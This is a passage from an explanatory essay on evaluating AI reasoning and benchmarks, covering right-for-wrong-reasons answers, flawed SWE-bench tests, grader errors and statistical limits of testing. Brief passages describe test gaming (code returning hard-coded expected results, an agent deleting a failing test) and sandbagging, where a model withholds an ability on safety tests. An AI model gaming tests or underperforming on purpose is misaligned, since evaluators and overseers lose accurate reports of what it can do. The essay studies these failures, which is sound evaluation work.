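| Numerical coincidence | A wrong method gives the right number | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Checking three cases and asserting the rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle steps | The right result appears after steps that don't lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be true | 18 |
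| Outcome irrelevance | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, the largest group, are mostly missing checks rather than false statements. A strict examiner would deduct marks for them, but a practical engineer might not. Numerical coincidences are harder to excuse. In one example from Mang and colleagues, the solution gives a probability of 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 either way.

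In another case, each round reflects a point in the horizontal axis, shifts it up by 2, then reflects it in the vertical axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds but reported undoing six. Its answer was still correct because two rounds return any point to its starting place. Had the question specified four rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 3) instead of the correct (−7, −1).

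### Answers that don't come from the steps

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working, and collected its 64 most likely answers to each question. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of questions, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the questions on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives.

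Sixty-four random guesses would find an AIME answer only about 6% of the time, so the model clearly had some access to answers without written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think it had memorised some of them in training, although they accept that the evidence is correlational. The gap between 83% and 63% is also less reliable than it looks, because it amounts to about four questions if the probe used the 21 miracle-step cases in the table.

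If memorisation explains the correct answers, the propagation model does not describe these solutions well. The AI system would have recalled the answer, not reached it through errors in the text that cancelled out. Its success would then be weak evidence that it could answer a question whose answer it has never seen.

Having the correct answer doesn't reliably help a model produce good reasoning. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models the correct answers to questions and measured how well they found faulty steps and how well they wrote their own reasoning. Neither ability improved consistently.

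### Leading models and training on rubrics

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model had one attempt per question, and people checked the results.

| Model | Unsound solutions among right answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4 of 29 | 14% |
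| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

These rates show that the problem wasn't confined to small models. They don't indicate how often the models reason badly in general, because of how the researchers chose the questions. o4-mini tended to write very brief solutions, so some of its answers judged "unsound" may have had sound reasoning that it left out.

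Mang and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer. They used Gemini to write a ten-point rubric for each training question and a small scoring model to apply it. On AIME 2024, with 1,024 attempts per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer whose reasoning Gemini judged sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. They also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

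The human checks in the paper's appendix show a smaller improvement. Among the correct answers that people examined, the reasoning was unsound in 152 of 403 (38%) for the model trained on answers alone and 153 of 457 (33%) for the model trained on rubrics. Rubric training added about 50 sound solutions but didn't reduce the number of unsound ones. The 71% figure leaves out solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it excludes flaws that the rubric could not detect.

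The AIME figures imply that the model trained only on answers had a pass@1,024 of about 58% before anyone checked its reasoning, which is below the 64% expected from random guessing. Gemini's checks remove most of the answers that were right by accident, but it accepted 9 of the 304 solutions that people had rejected, or 3%. If a model reaches the right answer to a question through unsound reasoning 30 times, there is about a 60% chance that a judge with that error rate accepts at least one of those solutions. The checked score is therefore also likely to rise with the number of attempts.

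### How much the rate depends on the rule

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, reports that small models reached 50–69% of their correct answers through flawed reasoning. The study covers 10,734 samples of stated reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic word problems, science questions, and questions that require facts from several documents. The 50% and 69% figures are the lowest and highest of the three models' averages across these tasks. Rates for single tasks range from 44% to 84%.

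Advani opens with the example of a model that calculates 15% of 80 by writing "80 × 0.2 = 12". The right answer is 12, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the text contains two errors that cancel.

In the study, other language models score each step of a solution as 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly flawed or 0 for wrong. A solution counts as flawed if its average score is below 0.8, so one bad step has less effect in a longer solution.

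| Cut-off | One wrong step makes a solution flawed if it has at most | One partly flawed step does so if it has at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 steps | 1 step |
| 0.8 | 4 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.9 | 9 steps | 4 steps |

At a cut-off of 0.8, a five-step solution with one fatal error passes, but a four-step solution with the same error fails. At 0.9, every solution of five to nine steps with one wrong step would fail. Advani tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 but gives rates only for 0.8. The headline figure could therefore change a lot under an equally reasonable rule, but we can't tell by how much from the published figures.

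The paper also describes the judges inconsistently. Its appendix names different judge models and says they answered a yes-or-no question about whether the supplied context fully supports a step. Under that test, a true statement that relies on outside knowledge counts as flawed. This might help explain why the rate was highest on the task that depends most on supplied facts.

Other studies, using different rules, report very different rates. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of language models to look for defects in 1,920 solutions to AIME 2026 questions. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied an automated monitor to MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories.

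| Right answers examined | What counts as flawed | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard physics questions (Yeadon and colleagues) | A false claim, but not an omitted proof of something plausible | 16% |
| AIME 2026 | At least one defect that the panel rates as minor or worse | 33% |
| Competition maths, small model trained on answers alone | Any of Mang's six types, as judged by people | 38% |
| MuSR | At least one flaw | 67% |

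The models and questions differ too, so the table can't isolate the effect of the rule. Still, a false positive rate means little without the definition of a flaw used to calculate it. On MuSR, the monitor also found no flaw in 19% of the wrong answers.

### Diagnoses, code and agents

Suppose a medical system correctly diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray but cites a shadow in the right lung as its reason, when the infection is in the left. A test that scores only the diagnosis will pass the system, but a doctor may use the explanation to decide where to look next. The explanation is then part of what the system delivers, and under a specification that covers it, the mistake would be an ordinary failure.

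Programs are usually graded with a set of tests, and a weak set can pass faulty code. The faulty middle-number program passes five of its six tests. Abou Assi and colleagues note that engineers often trim a test suite to the fewest tests that still run the same lines of code. For this program, two sets of four tests meet that standard, and only one includes the test that fails.

A program can also pass its tests without doing the task. Mang and colleagues mention code that contains the expected test results and returns them. A middle-number program written this way could pass all six tests and fail on almost any other input.

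An agent has other ways to pass. For example, one told to repair a program without changing its tests might delete the failing test, leaving only tests that pass. An agent's actions are part of its output, so deleting the test violates the specification, but a grader that checks only the final test results will miss it. Unlike a memorised answer in mathematics, the deletion can be detected from a record of the agent's actions, without access to its reasoning. If nobody had told the agent to leave the tests alone, the specification would also be at fault.

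### Whether an unsound step matters

Some reasoning errors are harmless. For example, the model trained on rubrics answered the question about the moving point by proving that two rounds cancel out and correctly concluding that the point started at (−7, −1). It then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3) for a position in an unnecessary check, but its conclusion did not depend on that check. Rubric training increased such irrelevant errors from 67 to 118, and Mang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model wrote out more steps.

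The objection also has a statistical version. If future inputs resemble those in a large test, the test already measures how often the system fails. In the example with 1,000 inputs, users will see a wrong answer 1% of the time, and learning that 10% of runs are unsound doesn't change that rate.

This objection seems right as far as it goes, but evaluators often have small tests, and inputs change. Suppose that on new inputs half of the corrupted results reached the answer, instead of a tenth. Failures would rise from 1% to 5% although the fault is the same. Abou Assi and colleagues likewise warn that a hidden defect may surface after an unrelated change to the code. The reply to the objection is therefore a prediction that a system that is right for bad reasons on one question should fail more often on related questions.

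The evidence from language models is mostly indirect. In the AIME 2026 solutions, Wang, Singh and colleagues found an average of 0.17 fatal defects when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong. This suggests that the defects often lead to wrong answers, but harder questions could produce more of both. Mang and colleagues found that rubric training also improved ordinary scores, which count only right answers. This fits the prediction if the training improved the reasoning, but the rubrics also gave the model more detailed feedback.

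Wang, Singh and colleagues asked the model to redo 505 solutions that had right answers but flagged defects. Only 27 answers became wrong when the model received the defects' locations, and 18 when it also received descriptions of them. This seems to favour the objection, because more answers should have changed if most of the originals had been lucky. But the model was answering the same question and could see its earlier solution, including the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on a different question.

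None of these studies ran a direct test, which would start with correct answers to the same question from the same model, some reached by sound reasoning and some not. The model would then apply each solution's method to altered versions of the question, and the researchers would compare how often the sound and unsound methods failed. Using the same question for both groups would keep differences in difficulty from explaining the result.

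A model's failure on an altered question doesn't prove that its first answer was luck. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell a sound machine-learning study from a version with a planted flaw. Sometimes a model chose correctly when the two appeared in one order but wrongly when the order was reversed. An automated check of the reasoning behind these correct choices found that the model had almost always identified the relevant part of the design and had usually explained the flaw correctly.

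## Sound work that is scored as failure

A failing score needs as much scrutiny as a passing one. The mistake may be in the answer key, the tests or the question rather than the output. A model may also have the right answer in a form that the scoring method doesn't detect.

### Faults in the key and the grading program

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders of one test suite for coding agents. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and 2 let incorrect work pass. Running a reference solution through the grader can't expose every such defect, because the reference and the grader may share a wrong assumption. When several models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong, but the fault could also lie in the question or the grading program, or the models could share an error.

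The program that runs a test can also cause correct answers to be scored as wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) first reported that GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, correctly answered 7 of 11 questions about exceptions to rules. In a rerun it answered all 11 correctly, and the paper withdrew the first figure as a probable artefact of the test program.

A correct answer can also lose credit because of its wording. *Veritas* (2026) examined MCP-Atlas, an agent benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 of 500 tasks, and on 72 it changed its verdict when given the same input again.

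### Tests that accept only one implementation

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. It must change the code to pass two sets of tests that it can't see. One set fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, and the other checks that the rest of the program still works. Because developers wrote the tests for one particular repair, another correct repair may not pass them.

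OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

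| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require implementation details that the description doesn't give | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the model must add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. The description of another task covers only one problem, a missing root in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The original repair fixed three separate problems with that function and the tests check all three, so a solution that fixes only the described problem fails.

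*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because their results were inconsistent, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks that reviewers found flawed are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If the reviewers were right, the true share is at least that high, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs network access.

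GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, so the 82 flawed tasks may not limit scores to 83.6%, as they would if all of them were impossible. On one of the 31, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's stated reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original repairs. A model that solves a problem independently can therefore fail a flawed test that an equally skilled model passes because its training data included the repair.

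Loosening the tests would not fully solve the problem. According to *RoboBugBench* (2026), the 2024 review looked only for tests that wrongly reject a solution, and later work found that 77% of the tasks accept at least one incorrect solution. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added stricter tests to catch these solutions, but on 53 of the 500 tasks the new tests depended on details of the original repair and had to be corrected. *SWE-ABS* calls this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but the figure is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, which is a poor guide to how many correct solutions those tests would reject.

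### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. A day after the announcement, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* on the forum LessWrong criticised the replacement. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark later reported that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

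OpenAI audited the benchmark itself and arrived at a higher figure, estimating that about 30% of it is broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents then investigated these tasks under human supervision and found 200 broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Not all of these flaws produce false negatives, since the count includes tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a false negative in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

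OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026 and named no replacement, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already switched to another benchmark, DeepSWE, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The switch raised GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, from 65 to 76 points on the company's coding index and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, The Decoder reports.

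### Questions with no solution

A model should respond to an unsolvable question by saying that it is unsolvable, but a grader that only compares numbers with an answer key can't give credit for that. In *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers*, Rahman, Ye and colleagues (2024) collected 363 faulty mathematics problems. In one, eight pounds of feathers and two ounces of gold cost $932, and so do fourteen pounds of feathers and three ounces of gold. The problem asks for the price of five pounds of feathers and five ounces of gold. GPT-4-Turbo answered $5,825, which follows from the algebra but requires feathers to cost minus $233 a pound.

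Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the study, detected a third of the faults without a hint and 96% when told that the problem might be faulty. These are old models, but the increase shows how much a test can understate an ability when the prompt seems to require a numerical answer.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute that began in June 2025 involved both unsolvable questions and output limits. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models that write out reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross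 a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. In every puzzle, accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero above a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalises.

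Lawsen (2025) blamed the test design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the study included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the longest answers to Tower of Hanoi would not fit within the limit of 64,000 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. A puzzle with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens.

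| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list if each move is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Over the limit |

The output limit only matters with 13 or more disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed at around 8. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stopped early because they wrongly estimated how much they could write. Some outputs did include a statement that the answer was being cut off to keep it short. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, which stopping early doesn't explain.

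The last column shows that a small, constant error rate could produce what looks like a collapse. A constant rate can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks.

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They point out that the models had mostly failed River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves.

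Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are easier than they sound because, with a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair return, which keeps every actor with their own agent. The paper attributes the original River Crossing failures to unsolvable cases, but unsolvable cases can't explain the failures with three pairs, and the retest used a different model.

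Tower of Hanoi remained difficult even when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the problem of length by asking for only a few moves at a time. Gemini still failed at about 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested only this puzzle, because it always has a solution, and also found failure at around 7 or 8 disks.

Models still failed to list long sequences of moves when retested, but this doesn't establish a general limit on reasoning. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one may be recall. That is a fair objection, but *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It describes a system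 that split a 20-disk puzzle among many calls to language models and completed more than a million moves without an error.

The permitted form of output still matters for newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 on a task that requires a long chain of reasoning steps. At the greatest depth, Sol 5.6 got 1 answer right out of 100 and Opus 4.8 got none. Accuracy reached 88% when code was allowed. Evaluators should use the score with code to judge whether a model can solve the problem in practice, and rely on the scores without it only if they want to know whether the model can track hundreds of steps unaided.

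### Answers that a probe can find

Changing the kind of output in the puzzles revealed more of what the models could do. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (Yan, Wang and Pan, 2026) looks for correct answers in the model's computation instead. One question gives the model several statements, including that Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto and every joto is bright. The model must say whether "Ivo is bright" is true, false or unknown.

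The researchers scored Qwen3.5-9B by comparing the probabilities it gave to the three answers, without letting it write any steps. On 1,000 such questions with reworded sentences, it chose "unknown" 999 times. Each answer was correct equally often, so its accuracy was 33%. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside the model just before it answers. It found the right answer 83% of the time on the same questions, and 97% of the time on questions worded like those used to train it.

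A second experiment added a fixed bonus to the score of each of the three answers. The researchers used other questions, without their correct answers, to choose bonuses that would make the model give each answer equally often. In this example, the correct answer is "true", and a score closer to zero means a more probable answer.

| Answer | Original score | Bonus | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −5.89 | 3.25 | −2.64 |
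| False | −6.18 | 1.55 | −4.63 |
| Unknown | −3.49 | 0 | −3.49 |

Accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. The change corrected 371 answers and made 102 correct answers wrong. Giving the three answers equally often can't explain the gain by itself, because randomly shuffling the new answers among the questions would return accuracy to about 33%. The original scores must have contained information about individual questions, hidden by a strong bias towards "unknown".

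Yan and colleagues go further and describe many such errors as "expression failures masking intact internal logic". The evidence for that is weaker. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may combine clues that the model itself never combines. A classifier that only counted words got 64% on questions with the familiar wording, so the probe's 97% partly reflects surface clues. The classifier got 38% on the reworded questions, which makes the probe's 83% more convincing. But information that a probe can read doesn't necessarily affect the model's answer. For the older model Pythia-12B, a probe reached about 65% on a similar test, yet the bonuses didn't improve the model's accuracy.

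The correction also requires the evaluator to know how often each answer should occur. Evaluators knew this for these balanced tests, but they often won't in practice.

A user who asks about Ivo and receives "unknown" has still received a wrong answer. The information inside the model didn't help them, so a grader is right to record a failure of the service. The score is misleading only when someone treats it as a measure of what the model could work out. The probe is more useful to the developer, because correcting a bias may be much easier than training a missing skill.

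### Ability, performance and withholding

A test measures performance, which is what a model does with a particular prompt, output format and set of tools. Ability is what the model could do under other reasonable conditions that don't supply the answer. A model may lack an ability, have it but not show it, or withhold it. A model withholds an ability when it could give the right answer under the test's own conditions but its computation steers it towards a worse one, for instance because training has rewarded low scores on certain tests. Researchers often call this sandbagging.

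One wrong output can't show which of these cases applies. Suppose the correct answer about Ivo is "true". A model that can't follow the argument and guesses will be wrong two times out of three. A model that always says "unknown" will be wrong every time, and so will one that withholds the right answer. A single wrong answer therefore raises the odds of either explanation over guessing by a factor of only 1.5, and it doesn't distinguish bias from withholding.

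The distinction matters most when a low score is taken as evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI uses evaluations of this kind to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If a test measures whether a model can write code for a cyberattack, a formatting error that causes a correct program to be marked wrong could make a dangerous model look safe. For a customer who wants working code, the same error is a failure regardless of what the model could have done.

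## What patterns of outputs reveal about unseen reasoning

An evaluator can tell a poor method from bad luck by examining many outputs, but not from a single one. Many outputs let the evaluator estimate a plausible range for how often the system fails, and the way its answers change when the question changes can rule out some explanations of how it works.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of the inputs it receives in use, and an evaluator tests it on *n* inputs drawn at random from that use. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

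(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tests, all passed | Exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

If a system passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A system with a failure rate above that bound would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing, so it isn't necessarily 95%. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

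The rule assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. On a test of only the four fractions that digit-cancelling gets right, the table would put the method's failure rate below 53%, although it fails on 99% of the full set of 720. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. The tests must also be independent, so asking one question in 300 slightly different ways doesn't count as 300 tests.

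The system must also stay the same. The count starts again after a repair, because the repair may have introduced a new fault. Providers of language models can change a model without changing its name. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) cites a comparison of OpenAI models from March and June 2023 in which accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

Even under ideal conditions, testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some uses demand. One requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the chance of another *t* hours without a failure is

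*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. The observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, before it had a 50% chance of lasting a billion more.

Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies under test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

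Cheaper computers have since made much longer tests possible. Looking back on their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the program that checks the answers is trustworthy. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can establish depends on the system and the budget. The checker is a serious constraint for language models, because if it can't recognise a certain mistake, three million passes provide no evidence that the model avoids it.

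### Equal scores from different methods

Two systems with the same failure rate on one set of inputs can behave very differently on another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. The term here means that training does not determine which of these models results, not that the specification of acceptable outputs is incomplete.

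Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary photographs. The researchers then corrupted the photographs in several ways.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
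| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

Scores varied more between copies of the model on corrupted images than on ordinary ones, which suggests that copies with equal scores on ordinary images had learned to rely on different features. A copy's score on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its score on corrupted ones. The lower average scores on corrupted images are less informative, because they only show that those images are harder.

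D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data, and the smaller number of such images didn't explain the difference. A hospital that tests one model therefore can't assume a retrained copy will behave the same way. Differences between seeds also weaken claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging models to estimate how much stronger the evidence for such claims should be.

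A model uses a shortcut when it relies on a cue that just happens to accompany the right answer. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. The horse had been responding to small, unconscious movements that questioners made when it reached the right number.

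Medical models have learned comparable shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, which found that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. Such a shortcut can arise if most X-rays of infected patients come from one hospital and most X-rays of uninfected patients come from another. A model can then score well by recognising the hospital, but it will do badly on X-rays from a third.

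Retraining with a different seed can help locate the cause. The ink marks predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so most retrained copies should learn the same shortcut. If the copies fail in different ways, the data probably did not determine which of several methods a model would learn.

### Four ways to vary the input

Pfungst's approach works for any system whose inputs the evaluator can control. The evaluator changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks for that effect. Here are four changes to the request "Simplify 16/64".

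| Change | New request | Correct response | Response of the digit-cancelling method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Write 16/64 in its lowest terms" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Changed fact | "Simplify 12/24" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Irrelevant addition | "Simplify 16/64, from my blue textbook" | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Missing input | "Simplify the fraction in the image", with no image | Ask for the image | None, as there are no digits to cancel |

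Only the changed fact exposes the faulty method, and 26/65 in place of 12/24 would not have done so. A program that looks up stored answers by their exact wording would instead fail on the rewording. A program that always prints 1/4 would pass the rewording and the irrelevant addition, so an evaluator who tested only for stable answers would approve it. (Similar changes can also test whether stated reasoning is faithful, but here only the answer counts.)

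### Answers without the image

Removing part of the input has exposed shortcuts in recent models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from six benchmarks about images and videos. When the researchers left out the images without telling the models, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. In a separate test of 200 questions about missing images, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time.

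Part of the accuracy a model keeps when the images are removed comes from guessing. On MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Random guessing would get 20% right, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 41.5 points to 23.8. It kept 57% of that lead, which is still a lot for a test of microscopy.

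Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on this benchmark therefore doesn't show that a system can read X-rays. But the result doesn't show that the leading models ignored the X-rays, since a model that could guess the answer from the question may still use the image.

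Wang, Zhang and colleagues separated the contributions of the image, the question and the answer options. They tested 13 configurations of openly available models on six medical benchmarks.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Adding the image raised scores by 14 points when the models had only the answer options, and by 9 points when they also had the question. The models therefore used the images, but the question often supplied some of the same information.

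Removing the questions that models can answer without the image introduces a bias of its own. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models got right without its image, which eliminated 77% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of five-option questions, so some questions were probably removed because of lucky guesses. The remaining questions will include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the remaining questions with the images, which is worse than guessing. Asadi and colleagues sensibly recommend using these scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

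### Rewordings and changed facts

The form of a multiple-choice question can reveal its answer. For example, the correct option may be the longest because its writer took care to make it precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found 306 medical questions with this flaw and used GPT-5.4 to edit the options so that the correct one no longer stood out. They kept the image, question and correct answer the same whenever possible. Across 17 model configurations, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average. In another 101 questions, removing conspicuous words such as "always" and "never" from the wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

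The edits might have made the questions harder overall, so the researchers also checked which wrong options the models chose. In the length experiment, models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unedited ones 2.9 points less often. If the questions had only become harder, models should have chosen both more often. The edits may still have made some wrong options more medically plausible, although reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits medically valid.

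A model can also fail by giving the same answer when a relevant fact changes. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) tests for this by pairing each medical image with a correct caption and a copy with one medical term replaced at random. A model that recognises a chest X-ray but ignores what the image shows might accept both captions.

These tests depend on the evaluator knowing which changes to the input should affect the output. A patient's occupation may be irrelevant to diagnosing a broken wrist but important for diagnosing a lung disease. If the evaluator wrongly treats it as irrelevant, a model that correctly changes its diagnosis because of it will seem unreliable.

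### An economics exam with irrelevant passages

Akimitsu tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked useful but had no bearing on the answer. Every model answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without one. Another language model graded most of the responses.

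| Share of responses | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Correct answer, explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution, explanation requested | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the stated reasoning, explanation requested | 85.9% | 84.6% |

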